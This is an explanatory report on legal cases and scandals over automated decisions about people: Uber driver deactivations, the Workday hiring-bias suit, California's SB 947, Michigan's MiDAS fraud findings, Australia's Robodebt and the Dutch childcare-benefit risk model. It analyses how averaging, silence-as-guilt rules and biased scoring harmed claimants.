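The court found only that Uber, which had all the records, had failed to prove that the reviewers had done enough. Uber could have reported how many alerts the team received, how many it dismissed and how long it spent on each. Requiring two people to agree may add little protection, since a second person watching the instruments made no difference in Skitka's experiments. If both employees see only the software's alert and the data that triggered it, they may well make the same mistake.

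The rulings also did not settle whether the drivers had cheated. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that three of the four drivers in this case won access to information, and the fourth did not show that Uber had wrongly refused him. Uber had some reason for caution, since a fraudster who learned exactly what triggers an alert could avoid it. The court ruled that a company may withhold some details but not everything. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the three rulings, explains that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons.

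Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to fully automated decisions. A driver may need an explanation just as much when an employee makes the final decision but relies heavily on a fraud score. Under the court's reading, a company whose employees conduct a real review does not have to explain how the software influenced them. Austria's data-protection authority had taken a broader view of the same rule in 2020.

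Uber did not comply promptly, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. CNIL's *Automated decisions* reports that the Dutch data-protection authority has since fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions, including decisions to deactivate drivers suspected of fraud. In a separate collective claim, WIE International alleges that Uber also sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement.

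### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected job applicants often cannot tell whether a person read their application. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, a company whose software many employers use to handle applications. He alleges that its AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over 40, say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

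The plaintiffs' main theory is disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, if the software recommended 20% of applicants under 40 but only 12% of equally qualified older ones, an employer could be liable for the gap without knowing it existed, unless it had a legally accepted justification.

Workday was not the employer, so Mobley first had to show that he could sue it. The court let him argue that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported him. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by Seyfarth, a law firm that defends employers, warns that this could greatly expand the liability of companies that sell hiring software. But if the law covered only employers, a vendor could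 repeat the same unlawful screening for thousands of customers, and only the customers would be liable, even though they did not write the program.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the group may include millions of applicants. BriefGlance's *AI on Trial* (2026) gives 7 March 2026 as the deadline to join for people who were 40 or over and had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020.

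At this stage of the case, the plaintiffs had to allege a common policy, namely that Workday's system scored, sorted, ranked or screened applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes this standard as a "low bar". The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the system treated older people worse, so the size of the group is not evidence of discrimination.

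In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeal courts elsewhere had reached the same conclusion. The judge refused to dismiss the age claim. According to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed In Lawsuit Against Workday* (2026), she also let claims under California law proceed, although Workday had argued that the state's law did not cover people outside California applying for jobs outside the state.

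No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. The plaintiffs' rejections alone cannot show whether it does, because most applications for popular jobs fail. Someone with a 2% chance each time has about a 13% chance of 100 rejections in a row. Better evidence would include a comparison of the software's recommendations for similar applicants of different ages, and data on how often employers followed them. A lower success rate for older applicants could also come from the employers' own requirements, or from managers who rejected people the software had ranked highly.

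Workday's software may also turn out to be fairer than the recruiters who use it, since they can be prejudiced too. But a fault in shared software could harm the same applicant at several employers, whereas a biased recruiter affects applicants to only one.

### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law's text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to "rely solely on an ADS", meaning an automated decision system, when they discipline or dismiss someone. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes it more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

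An employer may still rely primarily on the software if it meets several conditions:

1. A person must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the software's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.
2. If the person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
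3. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software, that a person checked the result, and whom to contact about it.
4. If the employee asks, the employer must provide a meaningful description of the employee's own data that the software used.

Once someone shows in a case that an employer used such software, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed these rules. This should help workers, because the employer has the records, as Uber did. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier draft let workers sue for damages themselves. The final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

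Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, objecting that it would require notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the vetoed bill would also have covered hiring and independent contractors. The new law covers neither, so it would not help Mobley, or a driver whom Uber lawfully treated as a contractor. It defines an automated decision system as one that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and it excludes calculators and databases. An employer could therefore argue that the law does not cover an accounting program like Horizon.

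The law applies to school districts, so it would cover a teacher in the same position as those in Houston. She could ask for a description of her own data, but not for the formula or the other teachers' results, which Smith thought she needed to check her score. The law also lets an employer corroborate a score with a supervisor's evaluation, without requiring the supervisor to write it before seeing the score. If Houston's supervisors did change their ratings to match EVAAS, the district could have used those ratings to confirm a wrong score.

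## Michigan and Australia, 2013 to 2026: automated accusations against benefit claimants

California's new law requires employers to corroborate a computer's output before dismissing someone because of it. Michigan's unemployment agency did nearly the opposite between October 2013 and August 2015. Its software asked people whether they had lied to get benefits and recorded that they had if they did not reply within two weeks. From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran a larger scheme, known as Robodebt, which made claimants disprove debts produced by an unlawful calculation. Both agencies used income averaging, which divides a person's earnings over a long period equally among the weeks or fortnights in it. The computers in both schemes were mostly applying the rules the agencies had given them, so the schemes could go wrong without a software bug.

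### How Michigan's software compared records

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the system well in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), his ruling in a lawsuit that five claimants brought against contractors and officials.

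Claimants reported to the agency every two weeks, but employers reported wages by the quarter. The agency asked employers to break each quarter's wages into 13 weekly amounts. If an employer did not, MiDAS divided the total by 13, a practice the agency called income spreading.

Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other nine weeks. MiDAS would assign her $400 in every week of the quarter, making those nine reports look false.

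This appears to have happened in Khadija Cole's case. The agency decided that she had earned $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks from 5 April to 28 June 2014, and that it had overpaid her $362 each week. Hardly anyone with irregular work earns the same amount to the cent for 13 weeks, which suggests that a formula produced the figures. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case does not prove that she was entitled to the money, but the weekly figures were still poor evidence against her.

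Lawson saw nothing inherently wrong with using averages to investigate a possible overpayment, but he objected to finding someone guilty of fraud on that basis alone. CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had suggested using averages only when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

### Silence as proof of fraud

Under Michigan law, an overpayment is fraud only if the claimant caused it by intentionally misrepresenting or concealing something important. MiDAS had no means of judging intent, so it used this procedure instead:

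1. It posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and sent an email asking the person to check the account, or mailed the form to the last known address. The email did not mention fraud.
2. It allowed 10 days for an online reply or 14 for a paper one.
3. If no reply came, it recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency.
4. If a reply did come, it followed a chain of if-then rules, called a logic tree, to a result.

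Because MiDAS could review claims from the previous six years, many of the people it contacted had long since found work and stopped checking their accounts. The agency did not make sure addresses were current. When the post office returned letters as undeliverable, MiDAS kept sending letters to the same address.

People who did reply had to state on a form whether they had intentionally given false information, and then why they believed they were entitled to benefits. One of the eight possible answers to the second question was "I needed the money", which is true of most unemployed people. Anyone who chose it received a fraud finding, even if they had answered no to the first question. So did anyone who answered that somebody else had filed the claim or made the regular reports for them.

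In a companion ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan says CSG recommended giving claimants the evidence against them and the amount they might owe. The agency's new form included neither, and it dropped an earlier warning that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud. But CSG had also urged the agency to offer fewer answers that would clear a claimant, and to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh.

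Some claimants were careless. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, admitted deleting the agency's emails, and someone had opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. This reasonably counted against her claim that she had no notice, but was not evidence that she had lied about her job in 2013.

Silence is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely than innocent ones to stay silent. Suppose 200 of 1,000 flagged claimants had lied, and 60% of both the liars and the honest claimants never saw the form. The software would declare 600 people fraudulent, of whom 120 had lied. That is 20%, the same proportion as among all the flagged claimants, so the software would have declared these people fraudulent without any new evidence against them.

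### Penalties of four times the debt

MiDAS then issued the bill. For an overpayment of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the overpayment, so:

total demanded = overpayment + (4 × overpayment) = 5 × overpayment

For a first offence, the penalty was double the overpayment if it was below $500 and four times the overpayment if it was $500 or more. Interest ran at 1% a month. The agency billed Cahoo for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. It reversed the fraud finding in 2017.

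The notices were hard to follow. One explained the overpayment and another announced the fraud finding, but both had the same title and form number, often had different case numbers, and did not mention each other. Neither explained why the agency thought the claimant had acted intentionally. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS could trigger the seizure of their state and federal tax refunds, and the agency could garnish their wages. Some people first learned of the accusation when their refund did not arrive.

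The penalties also brought in money. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to balance the budget. This income gave the state less reason to ask why there were so many false findings, though it doesn't show that officials wanted them.

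### What the 93% error rate measured

The US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment systems, criticised Michigan's practices in November 2015, reporting that most of the intentional-misrepresentation cases it had examined were based on an unanswered questionnaire. Michigan's unemployment agency had already switched off automatic fraud findings that August, four months after claimants sued in *Zynda v. Arwood*.

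The state was slower to reopen old cases. The governor's office argued that state law barred it from reviewing findings more than a year old, although federal officials disagreed, according to Michigan Public (2016). Pressure from Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, and the *Zynda* settlement of 2017 eventually led to a review of all cases from the 22 months.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Reversed |
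|---|---|---|
| First batch of fully automated findings, 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| All fully automated findings, by August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings with some staff involvement, by August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both kinds together, by August 2017 | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |

The first row comes from the Associated Press (2017), and the next two come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The total in the last row comes from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The well-known 93% figure applies to the first batch, and 85% is the better figure for all fully automated findings.

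The 62,784 cases involved 49,910 people, since some had more than one. They exclude another 4,955 cases that claimants had already appealed. Adding these gives 67,739, one fewer than the 67,740 "individuals" in Lawson's ruling, so the spreadsheet the state gave him probably listed cases rather than people.

A reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant had been entitled to the benefits. The agency maintained that in most of the reversed cases it had overpaid people who had not intended to cheat. The reviewers also reversed every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire. That is right if failing to answer proves nothing, but it means the reviewers didn't establish what those claimants had done. The error rate is best read as the share of accusations that the agency could not support. That share is still very high for a finding that multiplied a debt by five.

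The row for cases with staff involvement suggests that a human reviewer would not have solved the problem. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count of this group, in which 72% of the reversals came from averaged wages. An employee who saw only the average had no better evidence than MiDAS used. Staff could also decide a case by following the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud if the claimant had not replied.

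The line between automated and human decisions is also unclear. MiDAS logged each stage of a case under an employee's name, or under the word "batch" if the software had moved the case forward. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee entered his old questionnaire answers and opened the investigation, and about four hours later the software moved it to a finding of fraud. One agency witness said she saw no evidence of automatic decision-making in the file, an answer Lawson found remarkable. The agency once estimated that only 14.8% of all the findings might have been automatic in the sense the *Zynda* plaintiffs meant, but its final review attributed 64% to the computer.

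### Bauserman's tax refund

Grant Bauserman drew benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of misleading it and demanded $19,910. He appealed online within the deadline, but the state's hearing office sent the matter back to the agency without resolving it. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. Three months later it finally considered what he had sent, decided that he had been eligible all along, declared its earlier findings "null and void" and returned the money.

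He had already sued on behalf of himself and others in September 2015. Teddy Broe, who joined the lawsuit, had missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he no longer used.

The first dispute was over whether the claimants had acted in time. They had six months to act against the state, and the agency argued that this period began when it issued its finding. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that it began when the state first took a claimant's property. The ruling allowed Bauserman and Broe to continue their case, but it excluded a third plaintiff and many other people who had not acted within six months of their first loss.

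In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that claimants could seek damages from the state. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote for the majority that a constitutional right without a remedy is only a hope. Courts could therefore award damages against the state unless the constitution gave another branch the job of enforcing the right, or another branch had already provided an adequate remedy. The agency pointed to its appeals process, but the majority replied that an appeal about one person's benefits could not compensate people for the way the agency had used MiDAS to take their property. Justice David Viviano, in dissent, accepted that a court could order the state to stop violating the constitution, but he argued that only the legislature could create a right to damages and that the majority had taken over the legislature's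 role.

The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The claimants' lawyers, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, wrote in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* that more than 3,000 people would share the money. The state had separately promised $20.8 million in refunds. Many other people had the agency's findings against them reversed but got no money back because they had never paid anything.

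The federal claimants did less well. In 2020 Lawson refused to let Cahoo and the others represent everyone whom MiDAS had accused. He saw strong evidence that the system denied people a fair process, but it had failed them in different ways. Some never received a form, others received one they couldn't understand, and only some had their wages averaged.

Michigan has since outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. In 2025 a court approved a $55 million settlement in a separate lawsuit over the state unemployment agency's debt collection. The settlement affected more than 23,000 people who had claimed benefits since March 2020, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025).

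### How Robodebt created income

Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, pays people by the fortnight. Claimants report their earnings for each fortnight, and Centrelink reduces the payment accordingly. The tax office records earnings for the whole year. Under Robodebt, if the two records did not match and the claimant did not supply better information, the agency divided the annual figure among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

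A single person without children might have earned A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the 2015–16 tax year, then lost the job and received Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit, for the remaining 13. The basic rate was about A$523 a fortnight. Leaving aside small supplements and credits, the income test for that year ignored the first A$102 of fortnightly earnings, then reduced the payment by 50 cents for each dollar from A$102 to A$252 and 60 cents for each dollar above that.

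| | Each of the first 13 fortnights | Each of the last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit correctly paid | None claimed | About A$523 |
| Benefit after averaging | None claimed | About A$0 |

On averaged earnings of A$1,000, the reduction would be:

(0.50 × 150) + (0.60 × 748) = A$523.80

That is enough to cancel the whole payment. Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to about A$6,800, although the person reported every dollar truthfully. Comparing the averaged earnings with the tax return would not reveal the mistake, because both add up to A$26,000.

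Averaging could also err in the claimant's favour. If someone on benefit earned nothing in one fortnight and A$400 in the next, the correct benefit reductions would be zero and A$163.80. Averaging the earnings to A$200 a fortnight would give reductions of A$49 each, or A$98 in all, and hide part of a real overpayment. But only people for whom the calculation produced a debt received demands.

The calculation works if a person earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who gave expert evidence to the later inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits have earnings that vary. Students were especially at risk because the Australian academic year begins partway through the tax year, so a student who moves from study to full-time work can earn very different amounts in the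 two halves of one tax year.

### Who had to prove the debt

A mismatch between tax and benefit records is a sensible reason to look at a case. Before Robodebt, staff commonly checked mismatches by asking employers for payroll records. The new scheme mostly left this to claimants, who had to find payslips or bank statements from years earlier. Some employers had closed, and few people keep every payslip from a casual job. If a claimant did not produce the records, the scheme kept the averaged income figure.

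This reversed the burden of proof. The government was claiming that a person owed it money, so it should have had to show that the debt existed. Instead it relied on an assumption about how the person had earned a living, and treated a missing reply or payslip as a reason to accept it. The government also had legal powers to demand records from employers that claimants did not have.

Centrelink could recover the money by deducting it from later benefits and tax refunds or by using debt collectors. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, told reporters that Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017 (Michael West Media, *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair*, 2026). The inquiry later heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

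Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the Australian scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

### The early warnings and why the scheme continued

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The legislation required the department to work out entitlement from what a person earned in each fortnight, so the change in policy required a change in the statute. In its 2015 proposal to Cabinet, the separate department that ran Centrelink promised large savings but did not tell ministers that the scheme needed new legislation.

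Tribunals then began to reject the debts. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided that an average alone could not prove a debt and that the claimant had no duty to disprove it. Other members reached similar conclusions. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to many such decisions. But the scheme continued for more than two years after Carney's decision.

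One reason is that decisions at the tribunal's first level were private and did not bind later cases. The department could cancel one person's debt and keep using the same method on everyone else. It did not appeal, and so avoided the risk of a public ruling that applied to all of them. A claimant who lost had little chance of learning that another had won on the same point. The helpline that told subpostmasters nobody else was having trouble had a similar effect.

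Outside oversight did not stop the scheme either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined it in early 2017 and recommended clearer letters and better help for claimants, but did not declare averaging unlawful. The anti-corruption commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. In 2018 a law firm gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging alone could not support a debt, but the department never had the firm finalise the opinion.

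Officials may have persuaded themselves that an average was acceptable as a last resort when a claimant would not cooperate. Some claimants did owe money, and a benefits agency has to do something about people who ignore it, but the agency could have asked their employers. After several tribunal members had rejected the method, an official who still thought it lawful had good reason to seek a firm answer from a court or from the government's chief legal advisers.

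### The Amato order and the refunds

The Federal Court finally considered the point in 2019, in a case Victoria Legal Aid brought for Deanna Amato, a Melbourne local government worker. Centrelink had demanded about A$2,750 from her and seized her tax refund. Another claimant, Madeleine Masterton, had already sued, but the agency recalculated her debt to zero earlier that year, so the court no longer needed to rule in her case.

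On 27 November 2019 the court declared, with the government's consent, that the demand against Amato was invalid because the averaged income could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the debt. The order established that the agency had no proper basis for claiming she had been overpaid, and the same was true of every debt based on averaging alone. The government had stopped raising such debts a few days before the order. The order did not settle whether Amato or anyone else had in fact been overpaid.

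In May 2020 the Australian government promised to refund about A$721 million. A class action settlement that year added A$112 million in compensation. The government reduced to zero all debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) also records. Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister when the scheme began and was by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020.

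### The Royal Commission and the corruption findings

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on 7 July 2023. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland who led the inquiry, concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she had expected to learn how a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

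Holmes found remarkably little interest among officials in whether the scheme was legal. She also found that Cabinet had approved it on misleading advice, and that Morrison had allowed this by failing to ask why the need for legislation was no longer in the proposal. Morrison rejected that finding. The report also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The government accepted all 56 of her recommendations, some only in principle.

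The claimants' lawyers sought to reopen the earlier settlement because of the evidence about what officials had known. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that the commission first declined to investigate, saying her inquiry had already fully explored their conduct. It later began an investigation in April 2025 and published its findings on 11 March 2026.

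The commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager in the department that ran Centrelink, had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they prepared the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed the departments' shortcomings for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading.

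That contradicts Holmes less directly than it may appear to. The commission was deciding only whether the six people's conduct was corrupt, and a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that their key admissions to investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The commission made no new recommendations because the government had already carried out the relevant ones from 2023. ACOSS (2026), which represents Australia's welfare organisations, called the outcome devastating for the scheme's victims.

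Given these findings, only part of Robodebt can be attributed to misplaced trust in a machine. Many claimants paid because they assumed a government computer must be right, and some junior staff probably assumed the same. But the computers only did the division, and the officials who mattered most had access to lawyers who had told the department the method was unlawful.

### An automated verdict and an automated calculation

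Michigan and Australia made a similar arithmetical mistake, but better data would have helped Australia much more. Centrelink could have calculated benefits correctly if it had had everyone's earnings for each fortnight, and people like the one in the example would have owed nothing. Weekly wage records would have stopped MiDAS from generating false overpayments, but it would still have recorded a fraud finding against each person who missed a questionnaire. Michigan had automated a finding about claimants' state of mind, which wage records could not establish.

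Michigan's penalty made a false accusation more harmful. An Australian with a false debt of A$6,800 faced a demand for roughly that sum, while the same alleged overpayment in Michigan would have led to a demand for five times as much and a record of dishonesty. Dutch tax officials also demanded large sums back from parents over small lapses in childcare paperwork.

The two schemes' errors also differed in who could catch them. A caseworker who read Michigan's form could have seen that "I needed the money" was not a confession. Only someone who knew the legislation, or who asked a claimant when she had actually worked, could have caught Robodebt's mistake.

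Neither country's remedy would have been enough in the other. Michigan's ban on fraud findings based solely on discrepancies found by a computer would not have stopped Robodebt, which could demand repayment without accusing anyone of fraud. The Amato order would have protected Michigan claimants whose wages had been averaged, but not Cahoo, whose former employer had told the agency that she quit.

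## The Netherlands and its neighbours, 2013 to 2026: scoring people for fraud

The Dutch tax authority put parents heavily in debt by demanding that they repay childcare benefit. It pays the benefit in advance, works out the correct amount later and reclaims any excess. Until 2019 it read the law to mean that a parent who had made a small mistake could lose the whole benefit. From 2013 it also used a statistical model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model discriminated, but the most ruinous demands came from the authority's reading of the law and from fraud hunts that officials ran themselves. People still often describe the resulting scandal as the work of an algorithm.

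Paying benefits in advance helps parents who could not otherwise afford a nursery, but it is easy to abuse. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The affair strengthened a political campaign against benefit fraud that had been growing since 2011.

### How the risk model chose files

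Much of what is known about the model comes from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection authority published in July 2020. The model worked as follows:

1. Staff trained it on past examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. The training produced a scorecard, which assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery.
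3. Each month the model gave every application a score from 0 to 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher it scored.
4. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials. (The benefits office also described the rule as everything above 0.8, topped up with the next highest.)
5. An official checked each file and usually asked the parent for documents, which could delay payment.

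The director of the benefits office said the aim was to catch errors early, before a parent had received a year of payments she would have to repay. That is a sensible use of a risk score if the office responds to an error by correcting it.

The data protection authority calls the model self-learning because staff kept adding new examples and retraining it. This can make a model repeat the habits of the people who collected the examples. Suppose a group of 1,000 Dutch applicants and a group of 1,000 foreign applicants each make 100 mistakes, and staff check 10% of the Dutch files and 40% of the foreign ones at random. They will find about 10 mistakes in the Dutch files and 40 in the foreign ones. If the developers treat every unchecked file as correct, the model will learn that foreign applicants make four times as many mistakes as Dutch ones. Whether this happened in the Netherlands depends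 on how staff chose their examples.

Officials did not know why the model had selected a file. This could stop them from holding foreign citizenship against a parent when it had raised the score, but it also kept them from seeing when the cause was harmless, such as a nursery near the parent's workplace, and from telling the parent what needed explaining. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer.

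Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that European restrictions on fully automated decisions did not apply to the model, because a person reviewed each selected file. In the Uber case, the drivers had to argue over whether the reviewers in Kraków really reviewed anything. The Dutch review was more substantial, since officials could look at a parent's data and contact her, but it did not protect parents from the rules the officials then applied.

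### Nationality in the model and in manual searches

One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Parents who were not citizens scored higher, though they also needed points on other indicators to reach the top of the list. The tax authority said it had used this indicator since 2013, and surviving scorecards include it from March 2016 until October 2018. Staff then removed it because it no longer helped to predict errors.

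Citizenship can affect entitlement, because a foreign parent must be living in the country lawfully. But the indicator also raised the scores of foreigners who met this condition. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that the tax authority could have used their residence permits or, for EU nationals, their registration with a Dutch municipality to group them with Dutch citizens. It found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory.

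The model counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. Yet in a letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications service, the cabinet later accepted that parents with dual nationality had also been more likely to face checks. The model's citizenship indicator cannot explain that, so the likely cause is officials' manual searches.

Those searches were cruder than the model. According to Amnesty International, officials pulled the records of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals. In their own summary, the officials found no link between nationality and misuse of the benefit, and suggested that location was a better explanation. In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority was listing parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports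 that a nursery in Almere complained after half its parents lost their benefit, and that nearly all of those parents were of foreign origin.

The data protection authority did not find enough evidence that officials had discriminated by race. It could not establish that they meant to sort people by ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that using nationality would do so. Amnesty called the model's use of citizenship racial profiling, arguing that nationality is part of ethnicity. They disagreed partly about the legal definition, since both found that parents had been treated worse because of their nationality without good reason. In December 2021 the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of dual nationality. A press article in the AI Incident Database adds that being on a separate fraud blacklist raised a parent's risk score, so officials' suspicions could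 affect the model's scores.

### How a €100 mistake could cost €11,520

Parents pay part of the cost of childcare. If a parent paid her share late or only in part, or had not signed the contract with the nursery, officials could reclaim everything she had received.

Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 96% of the poorer family's costs, the maximum rate, and 33.3% of the richer family's, the minimum. Each family underpays its own share by €100.

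| | Poorer family | Richer family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €11,520 | €3,996 |
| Repayment if any lapse cancels the benefit | €11,520 | €3,996 |
| Repayment if only the unpaid €100 is left out | €96 | About €33 |

The strict reading therefore took the most money from the families who could least afford it. Officials could also label a parent a fraudster however minor the error. The tax authority automatically classed a parent's error as deliberate or grossly negligent if she had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total. Parents classed this way could not repay in instalments. Amnesty reports that staff used the €3,000 threshold to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

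Like Michigan's software, the threshold replaced an inquiry into intent with a fact that was easier to check. The amount of a debt is weak evidence of whether a parent meant to cheat, especially if the tax authority calculated it by cancelling a whole year's benefit over a missing signature.

The courts could have stopped this much earlier. For years the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the tax authority could take the size of the lapse into account. It reached this new reading without any change to the law's wording, though judges have reason to be wary of softening a statute passed by parliament. In 2021 the court admitted that it had kept to the old reading for too long.

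### How much of the harm came from the model

It helps to ask what would have happened to parents without each part of the system.

| Cause | Effect on parents | Would it have remained without the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | More checks on high-scoring applicants, and delayed payments | No |
| Manual fraud hunts | Investigations of a suspect agency's clients, and searches by nationality | Yes |
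| Strict reading of the law | Repayment of the whole benefit after a small lapse | Yes |
| Automatic label of intent or gross negligence | No repayment in instalments | Yes |

The model's limited output also suggests that it cannot account for most of the harm. At 100 files a month, it would have sent officials about 7,200 files in six years, while the government has recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims. The comparison is rough because the figure of 100 comes from staff whom the data protection authority interviewed in 2019, and the monthly number may have been higher earlier.

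The model still mattered to the parents it selected, because under the strict reading of the rules a check could ruin them financially. A biased score therefore put foreign parents at greater risk of ruin. If officials had asked only for the missing €96, the same score would have unfairly inconvenienced them. Amnesty states in its report on the model that it does not attribute all the harm to the model.

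The tax authority also had to show that its anti-fraud work recovered enough money to pay for itself. This gave managers a reason to prefer large repayment demands, whether a case came from the model or from a tip.

### Warnings, resignation and two parliamentary reports

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's harsh treatment of 232 families in one investigation. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised her managers that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate the parents, but they did not follow her advice. When the data protection authority asked about nationality that July, the tax authority replied that it held no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this answer had been wrong or incomplete.

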